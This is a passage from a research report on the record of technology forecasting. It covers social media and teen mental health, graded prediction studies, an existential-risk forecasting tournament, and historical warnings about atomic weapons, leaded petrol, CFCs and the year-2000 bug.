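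If depressive symptoms follow a bell curve, a rough calculation suggests that the average has to rise by about 0.6 standard deviations to increase the share above a fixed cut-off from 12% to 29%. The measured effects are about a seventh of that or less. For Haidt to be right, the effect on young girls, or on a whole group of friends after years of use, would have to be several times larger than the effect on these students and adults. That is possible, since no experiment has tested it, but Haidt has not shown it. Some of the rise may also come from teenagers being more willing to report symptoms.

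Haugen's documents did not settle the matter. One slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and Meta pointed out that on most other problems, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These answers show what girls believed about Instagram, which a company should take seriously, but they don't measure its actual effect.

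The Task Force had treated depression as something that put young people at risk online, but did not list it as a possible effect of using the sites. If Haidt is right, it missed the most important problem, though Odgers disputes that a problem of that size existed. In 2023, after the US Surgeon General had warned about social media, NetFamilyNews, a blog by a former Task Force member, returned to the finding that a child's state of mind and home life predict online risk.

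### Australia's ban

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Haidt had recommended the same minimum age. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Account ownership fell most clearly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026).

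Researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents and found much the same. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and others borrowed one from friends or family (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). About two thirds had met an age check, but it often just asked how old they were. The regulator also found that parents knew less about their children's habits than before (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Study*, 2026). Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports that children did not switch to AI chatbots in any measurable number.

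These results support the Task Force's earlier doubts about age checks, though they cover only three months. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are moving towards similar laws. The ban has not yet tested Haidt's theory, because he expects children to benefit once most of their friends leave the platforms, and most have stayed.

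### American juries and settlements

American courts have moved faster than researchers. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies have appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state and to change how its apps work for teenagers. The agreement settled a case that began in 2023, when 29 states blamed features such as infinite scroll, notifications and recommendations (TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026)).

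The Los Angeles verdict does not show whether Haidt or Odgers is right. A jury in such a case decides whether a company's carelessness probably contributed to one person's injuries, and a product can seriously harm some teenagers while having little effect on the average teenager. A company may also settle to avoid the risk of a much larger award.

The second Los Angeles trial would have added a little more evidence, but every defendant settled before the jury could give a verdict. The case concerned two teenagers who said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on the other platforms at about 9 (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026)). TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial, and Meta settled with the second teenager two days after jury selection began. On November 2, lawyers announced that Snap, the last defendant, had settled (Reuters' *Snap settles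 with two teens during trial* (2026)).

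## Which kinds of problem were foreseen, and by whom

The table sorts the clearest verdicts from the eight cases by kind of problem. A dash means that the cases offer no clear example.

| Kind of problem | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | Missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Delayed illness from radiation | Reactor accidents, harmful nanoparticles | Smog from cars, fallout from bomb tests, electromagnetic pulse | Gut bacteria that spread cancer, grey goo |
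| Military rivalry | Nuclear arms race, bombs from civilian technology | Cyberattacks on infrastructure | False warnings of missile attack | Bombs hidden in American cities |
| Jobs | Collapse of cotton tenancy | Migration of Southern farm workers | Falling pay after 1973 | Mass unemployment, the end of middle managers |
| Privacy | Data leaving the home, posts reaching employers | Linked government files, misuse of genetic data | — | — |
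| Economic power | Patents on gene tests | National "super banks" | Ownership of recombinant DNA, dominant internet companies | — |
| Thought and politics | Dictators' use of social media | Propaganda on television, online echo chambers | — | End of the two-party system |
| Harm from a business model | Irritation with radio advertising | Manipulation by online sellers | Sponsors' power over programmes, feeds ranked to hold attention | — |

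Forecasters foresaw privacy problems best. People began to worry about computer records in the 1960s, and most later lists of expected problems included privacy, so forecasters had thirty years to consider it before the web arrived. Their usual mistake was to expect that governments would hold the data and would demand it from people, when companies got much of it from willing customers.

Forecasters' most persistent false alarm was mass unemployment, which they predicted in the 1930s and again in the 1950s and 1960s. *Has Futurism Failed?*, by Rejeski and Olson, describes a more optimistic version of this forecast, the "leisure society" that Daniel Bell and others expected from automation, which never came either. Forecasters were much better at identifying who would lose out, such as tenant farmers and workers with little schooling.

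Most failures to foresee what companies would do happened because their business models couldn't be predicted from the technology alone. In 1995, nobody could have learned from studying a web browser that a search company founded three years later would make its money from advertising. The Asilomar organisers had less excuse for missing commercial interests, because Berg already knew about Stanford's patent application.

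Few forecasts about how technologies would affect thought and politics count as clear successes, partly because researchers still disagree about how much television or ranked social media feeds changed people's opinions.

### Direct and indirect effects

If direct effects were easier to foresee than indirect ones, as the remarks about cars and traffic jams suggest, physical harm should have the best record in the table. It does not. Six of the eight cases include a table of verdicts, and together these tables cover 48 claims:

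| Type of effect | Claims | Foreseen | Partly foreseen | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Indirect | 43 | 18 | 18 | 7 |

This is a poor test of the hypothesis. Four of the five direct claims came from one group of biologists worried about escaped bacteria, and the tables concentrate on social claims. The tables also measure only precision, because a problem that an author missed has no row.

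The problems that were missed fit the hypothesis better. At least twelve problems arose that the main lists of their time had left out, and nine of them were indirect. Eight of the nine appear in the table above or in the account of nuclear power: false warnings of attack, falling pay, the ownership of recombinant DNA, dominant internet companies, sponsors' power, ranked feeds, deaths from evacuation and the rising cost of reactors. The ninth is the shortage of genetic data from people without European ancestry. However, most of the problems that were foreseen were also indirect, probably because a technology has many more indirect effects than direct ones.

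Forecasters missed three direct effects: smog, fallout from tests and electromagnetic pulses. Each depended on a scale or setting that nobody had yet seen, so even someone who understood one car or one bomb very well could miss it.

Many of the indirect effects that forecasters predicted correctly involved people or institutions using a new tool to pursue a goal they already had. Governments had long wanted the weapons their rivals had, so Franck's committee could predict an arms race without a theory of how society would change. Similarly, police already wanted to identify suspects, employers to learn about applicants, and dictators to find their opponents.

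This kind of reasoning is good for predicting what one actor will try to do, but much less reliable for predicting the overall result. Employers did replace workers with machines, as Wiener expected, but other employers hired most of those workers.

Longer chains of reasoning are riskier still. In a passage that Caslon Analytics quotes, Ogburn argued that the cost of owning an aircraft would lead some families to have fewer children. He reasoned by analogy with the car, which had led some couples to postpone a child. The argument about cost was sensible, but very few families ever bought an aircraft. If a forecaster has an independent 70% chance of being right about each link in a chain, a three-link forecast will come true only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%).

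### What the large counts found

The eight cases are a small, hand-picked sample. Several researchers have instead graded hundreds of predictions. Most of these studies cover inventions as well as social problems, so they test general skill at forecasting technology.

The historian George Wise compared predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what had happened by 1976. His sample contained 1,556 predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980). Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

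Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Armstrong, describing the same study, reports that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do a little better. This disagreement matters less because a sample that large would have revealed a big advantage.

Armstrong thinks a little expertise helps and more adds almost nothing, so he advises, "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert." One reason he gives is that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was that the numbers increase, but only about a quarter found it, because most tested only sequences, such as 8, 10, 12, that fitted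 their first guess. Armstrong suspects the more expert people feel, the less they use evidence against their view.

He does think experts can be useful for describing the present. That fits the record of Ogburn and his colleagues, whose best forecasts mostly described changes already under way.

Expertise may help more when it includes knowing the specific limits of a technology. Luu graded futurists and found that those who studied the details did better than those who argued from one big idea, as Kurzweil did from exponential growth.

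#### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better.

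About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Those odds run from 1:5 to 5:1, or a 17% to 83% chance. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list more than an 83% chance.

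About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend and ask what people would do with the improved computers.

Extending a trend works only while the trend lasts. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, cites a 1983 article on marriage that raised the concern that, at the pace of 1960 to 1980, the share of American wives aged 25 to 44 who had jobs or were looking for them would match the share of husbands, 97.1%, within fifteen years. The rise slowed long before that. Still, quantitative methods seem to help on average. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine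 features of forecasts and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

Kahn and Wiener's success in forecasting computers also shows how little a good technical forecast reveals about social problems. Forecasters in the 1960s foresaw that businesses would use computers everywhere, but many wrongly expected middle managers to vanish.

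#### Pool and the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, who accurately described linked databases in 1968, later studied what people had expected from the telephone. Elon University lists predictions he recorded in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). People thought the telephone would spread democracy, promote world peace, let people move out of cities, reduce loneliness, invade privacy, and help both the police and criminals.

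Forecasts about the telephone included both more crime and better policing, so they could hardly all be wrong. Pool and his colleagues noticed that journalists and reformers hoped the telephone would defeat crime, but the people who built telephones and the people who fought crime did not share that hope. Historians and social scientists had made very few important forecasts about the telephone.

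People later said nearly the same things about the internet. This makes the good record on privacy less impressive, because someone in 1990 could have predicted the internet's problems quite well by repeating what people had said about the telephone. Those predictions would have been little help in foreseeing problems with anything new, such as a search engine that sells advertisements.

Book and Frontani report Pool's finding that the best forecasters combined technical analysis with market analysis, asking both whether a device would work and whether people would pay for it. Even such a forecast could be spoiled by a later invention. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a Hungarian company that began sending news, concerts and lectures over telephone lines in 1893 and attracted more than 6,000 subscribers. It was therefore reasonable to expect the telephone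 to become a broadcasting medium, but radio did the job better.

Pool also warned that "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", since nobody can rerun history without the telephone. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a technology caused a social change.

#### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky reports on a study he commissioned from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb searched 475 files for predictions about technology. The files made up about a third of the nonfiction of three famous science-fiction writers, and included none of their fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and that Arb could mark right or wrong. The last column is the total minus the technical predictions.

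| Writer | All predictions right | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

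Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein all predicted technologies more accurately than their effects, as had the Americans Wise studied. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people already believed. Of the difficult predictions, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17.

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine", and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, says the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky has a stake in the answer, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history and wants people to take such forecasts seriously. He admits he has no benchmark for a good score. A different sample can give a very different result. In a comparison of experts and psychics from the Center for Inquiry (1997), the experts beat the psychics 35% to 14%, counting partial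 hits, but Asimov got nothing right.

About 38% of the 48 claims from the eight cases came true much as described, and 77% came true at least in part. *Flawed Forecasts*, a Christian Science Monitor review of a book by Steven Schnaars, gives the book's forecasts a lower success rate, about 20%.

All these percentages measure precision, the share of a writer's predictions that came true. They leave out the challenges that the writer never mentioned, so a score like Arb's is weak support for MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that many of the past century's challenges were unforeseeable. The score also covers only three writers, and other people may have foreseen challenges that those three missed.

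### Scientists, critics, novelists and officials

No profession did consistently well in the eight cases. Scientists, for example, made one of the best forecasts and one of the worst. Franck's committee, which had asked how a rival government would respond to the bomb, predicted the nuclear arms race in 1945. Langer, who assumed that everyone would simply adopt the new machines, predicted in 1940 that uranium would abolish social classes.

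Critics of technology have a similarly mixed record. Morozov was right that dictators would use social media against their opponents, at a time when many people expected the opposite. "The Triple Revolution" wrongly predicted that private companies would stop creating jobs.

Training in social science does not seem to make people better at foreseeing societal problems. UCLA Anderson Review describes studies in which social and behavioural scientists predicted the pandemic's social and psychological effects no more accurately than ordinary people, and often less accurately. Journal of Accountancy's *Signs of the Times* reports a similar result from Berkeley psychologist Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of 284 political and economic experts. The more specialised the experts were, the less accurate their forecasts tended to be.

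Officials issued a perceptive warning about displaced cotton workers in 1937, but CIA officials estimated in 1948 that the first Soviet atomic bomb would probably come in mid-1953, almost four years later than it did.

#### Two stories about atomic war

Novelists could describe atomic war before anyone had a reason to plan for it, as H. G. Wells did in *The World Set Free* (1914). In the novel, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and cheap power puts miners and many others out of work. A world war breaks out in the 1950s, and airmen drop "atomic bombs" by hand. The bombs keep exploding long after they land and leave the centres of cities uninhabitable.

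Wells foresaw that one small weapon could destroy a city, and he partly foresaw lingering radioactivity. He was much less accurate about governments, which in the novel use the bombs almost as soon as they have them. The survivors then give up war and form a world state. Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and later said it had helped him see what his idea might mean.

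Heinlein's short story "Solution Unsatisfactory" appeared in May 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War. In the story, American researchers fail to build a uranium bomb but invent a radioactive dust that can kill everyone in a city. The dust ends the war with Germany in 1945. The characters realise that they have no defence against it and other countries will soon make it too. After a short war with a successor to the Soviet Union, an international air patrol takes control of the dust, and its American commander becomes dictator of the world.

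Heinlein's 1941 story "Solution Unsatisfactory" predicted the wrong weapon, radioactive dust, which Compton's report that year also treated as a serious possibility. It also predicted a dictatorship that never came. But it described the central political problem, a decisive weapon that no country could keep to itself, four years before Franck's committee did. The story is a stronger forecast of the bomb's politics than the committee's report.

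In their nonfiction, by contrast, Wells predicted better than Heinlein. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. Heinlein's nonfiction had the worst record in Arb's study. A reader in 1941 who knew Heinlein's other predictions would have had little reason to trust this one.

People also remember these two stories because somebody built the bomb. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, a science-fiction writer makes the point with an example from his own work. Years before Facebook, he wrote about an organisation that deliberately spreads false ideas and tracks them through the internet. He meant it as a parody and never expected it to come true. He thinks most successful predictions in fiction are accidents of this kind, and that the genre has been especially bad at predicting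 social change.

This evidence does not support ranking the four groups, because they answered different questions. The CIA had to give a date for one event, while Wexler's group wrote only broad headings. Novelists chose whatever made a good plot, and nobody has graded all the plots that never came true. A fair comparison would require asking every group the same questions at the same time.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

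The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to such a comparison in 2022. Its tournament included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For four months they forecast the same events and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

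The two groups disagreed most sharply about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The gap narrowed little over months of debate.

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Scores on standard tests for language models fill the top three rows.

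| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

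Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, the experts by much less. This may not mean that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, because they were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

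In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The AI result is weaker evidence than four independent questions would provide, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably determined the outcomes of all four.

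Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That fits Armstrong's view that some knowledge helps, though the public sample may also have put in less effort. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than the difference between any two groups.

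Forecasters' accuracy about the near future had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the tournament cannot show which group to believe about extinction. The questions resolved so far mainly concern technical progress and rare events. The next ones resolve in 2030, and one is about how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work.

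## Warnings that were made and not acted on

An accurate warning prevents harm only if someone with the power to act on it does. Experts foresaw the nuclear arms race and the harm from leaded petrol, but their warnings prevented neither. When other experts warned that chemicals in spray cans would damage the ozone layer and that computers would fail in the year 2000, governments and companies did much of what those experts called for.

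### Bohr at Hyde Park

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned that the British and Americans were building an atomic bomb. He expected an arms race after the war unless the Allies agreed on controls, and he thought they should start talking while they were still fighting on the same side. He took his concerns to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum that July, quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he wrote that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

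*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and agreed in writing that the idea of telling the world about the bomb to control it "is not accepted". The version in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) also orders enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

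Roosevelt did not show the agreement to his advisers. After he died, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one, according to the notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

In his 1944 *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive), Vannevar Bush worried that Roosevelt hoped to keep the peace through a British and American monopoly on the bomb. Bush thought this might drive the Soviet Union to build its own bomb in secret and lead to a clash in about twenty years. In a later paper for Stimson, he and James Conant estimated that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years, and proposed a free exchange of scientific information, with international inspectors. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the paper to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International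 Control*.

In July 1945 Stimson doubted that the United States could trust a police state with atomic secrets, but by September he thought that waiting to share control was the greater risk. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) proposed that the United States offer to stop making bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. Otherwise he expected "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character".

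### Two plans for control

In March 1946 a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed that an international authority take over every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards. Countries could still run less dangerous reactors under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

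Dean Acheson's committee, which had appointed the board, wrote in a covering letter that it was "a matter of serious doubt" whether any country besides Britain and Canada could build a bomb within five years. Bush and Conant signed the letter about eighteen months after estimating that the Soviets would need three or four years. The Soviet test came less than three and a half years after the letter.

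Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. His version would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs within three months and discuss enforcement afterwards. Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first.

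The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they were never adopted.

### Ignored advice or a certain refusal?

Leaders who ignored good advice seem to deserve some of the blame. Bohr wanted talks before anyone used the bomb, but none were held. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Most American officials expected their monopoly to last for many years, which made the bomb look too valuable to trade away.

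But Stalin would probably have refused any workable offer. In August 1945 he began a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In a private talk in 1946, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

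Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspection was probably the hardest problem. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have found the sites that American bombers needed to hit, and the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb of its own.

Most of this evidence dates from after Hiroshima, so it is a weaker guide to how Stalin would have answered Bohr's proposal in 1944. He would have disliked foreign inspectors then too, and an early approach would probably have failed. But it would have revealed little, because Soviet spies had already told him about the project. Even without an agreement, officials who took Bush and Conant's estimate seriously would have been less surprised by the Soviet bomb test in 1949.

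People who expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to end disagreed about what to do. Bohr and the Franck Report argued for international control. Several American generals and newspaper columnists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. By one listener's account, so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, four months after a chemist warned the US Public Health Service about it. In October 1924 tetraethyl lead fumes killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and 44 more needed treatment, according to a news cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

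Several health experts objected to leaded petrol at a conference the Surgeon General held in May 1925. Earlier that spring, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop very gradually. He thought that by the time the public and the government noticed, nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol and many cars would be unable to run on anything else.

The manufacturers replied that the country needed the fuel and that critics had not proved it harmed the public. A committee of seven experts then studied 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. It found no definite cases of poisoning from ordinary use and saw no good grounds for a ban.

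The committee knew that a short study could miss slow poisoning. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* records that it asked for public money to continue the research as the number of cars grew. The government did not provide the money, and the industry paid for nearly all the research over the next four decades. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) describes Kehoe, who directed much of that research, as the lead industry's designated spokesman.

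Patterson, a geochemist, argued in 1965 that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Smog, a different pollution problem, did the most to change the industry's position. To reduce it, carmakers fitted most new American cars with catalytic converters from 1975, and they needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins converters. Leaded petrol had largely left the American market by 1986, and European countries had banned it by 2000, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. Needleman contrasts the two years it took to put lead into petrol with the roughly sixty it took to remove it. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

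In the committee's defence, nobody in 1925 could have measured a small loss of intelligence in children, which later turned out to be among the worst effects. The failure to keep investigating is harder to defend. Engineers also knew of an alternative, ethanol, which prevents knocking too, but General Motors could not patent it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Henderson had described one case of what the British scholar David Collingridge later presented as a general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the Collingridge dilemma, people learn a technology's effects only after it has become hard to change. A few companies could have chosen another additive in 1923, but by the 1960s refineries and engines around the world had been designed for lead.

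The dilemma explains the long delay after 1925 better than it explains the original decision, because people had known for two thousand years that lead was poisonous. The Roman engineer Vitruvius had written about its fumes. The atomic bomb fits the dilemma even less well, because Bohr described the coming arms race before the first test. In both cases the people who could have acted knew something of the danger early on but had strong reasons to go ahead.

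Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could still correct cheaply after discovering a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they do not burn or poison people. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

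- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that governments often wait for evidence of harm before they act. The United States moved faster than usual on CFCs, banning most spray cans that used them in 1978, before anyone had detected a loss of ozone. But other uses kept growing, and the danger seemed to shrink. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut the figure to between 2% and 4%.

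In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this, because the forecasts didn't include the polar winter's ice clouds, which speed up the destruction. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop production almost entirely. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066.

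DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years but began supporting international limits in 1986. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed the search as rules became likely. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of political pressure, and DuPont could expect to profit from selling them.

Molina and Rowland only partly foresaw the damage to the ozone layer, since they had the right chemistry but did not predict the Antarctic hole. Their larger warning is the clearest example in this report of a forecast that helped prevent what it predicted. Governments acted because of the science, and atmospheric models suggest that about two thirds of the world's ozone would otherwise have disappeared by 2065.

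### The year 2000

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtracting these two-digit years would give the age of someone born in 1930 as −30 (00 − 30). The programmer Bob Bemer warned about the problem in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. They then spent perhaps $300 billion worldwide on repairs.

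Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Sceptics concluded that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug had been wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less to prepare than the United States and had few serious problems. Many small businesses had done nothing. The economist John Quiggin argued that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

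The repairers answer that these countries depended less on old custom-built software and benefited from corrected products that American companies sold everywhere. Testers had also found real faults in banking and payroll systems before the deadline.

The two sides are probably right about different systems. A bank cannot easily wait to fix an error until it has miscalculated interest on millions of accounts, so the warning about financial software seems to have prevented the failures it predicted. The popular fears of falling aircraft and long power cuts look more like false alarms, because places that prepared poorly had neither.

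### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has collected many more cases. Its first *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001, contained 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos and overfishing. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that contributors had to identify the first credible warning and what regulators did or failed to do. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors told them to judge decisions by the spirit of the times, not by hindsight. In most of the cases, regulators acted long after the first warning.

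The editors chose these cases because the warnings had proved right, so the collection cannot show how often warnings are right. They also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include, though they suggested the year-2000 bug for future study.

In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four as false alarms: an American swine flu scare, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease.

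Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms out of 88 is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily, but weak evidence about how many warnings are correct. They counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated unnecessarily. This left out alarms that led to no regulation, which can also be false alarms under this report's definition. They also put many cases in a group where "the jury is still out". A critic writing for Cambridge Network notes that this group included the MMR vaccine. By 2013, large studies had settled that question by finding no link between the vaccine and autism.

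### When warnings worked

The table compares the four cases at the point when people had to decide.

| Warning | Evidence of harm | Who had to act | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms race, 1946 | Two ruined cities, but no arms race yet | Two rival governments | None |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Dead factory workers, but no visible harm to drivers | A few linked companies | Ethanol, which they could not patent |
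| Ozone loss, 1987 | A measured hole over Antarctica | A small number of chemical companies | New chemicals they could sell |
| Year-2000 bug, late 1990s | Faults that testers could reproduce | Every owner of old software | Corrected software |

In both successes, anyone with the right instruments or software could check the evidence. In 1925 the harm to the public was invisible, and the companies that sold lead soon controlled most of the research that could have revealed it.

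Having few producers helped with CFCs, because diplomats had to win over only a handful of companies, but it did not help with leaded petrol, which had even fewer producers. The year-2000 repairs worked even though they involved millions of organisations, because each one protected itself by fixing its own computers.

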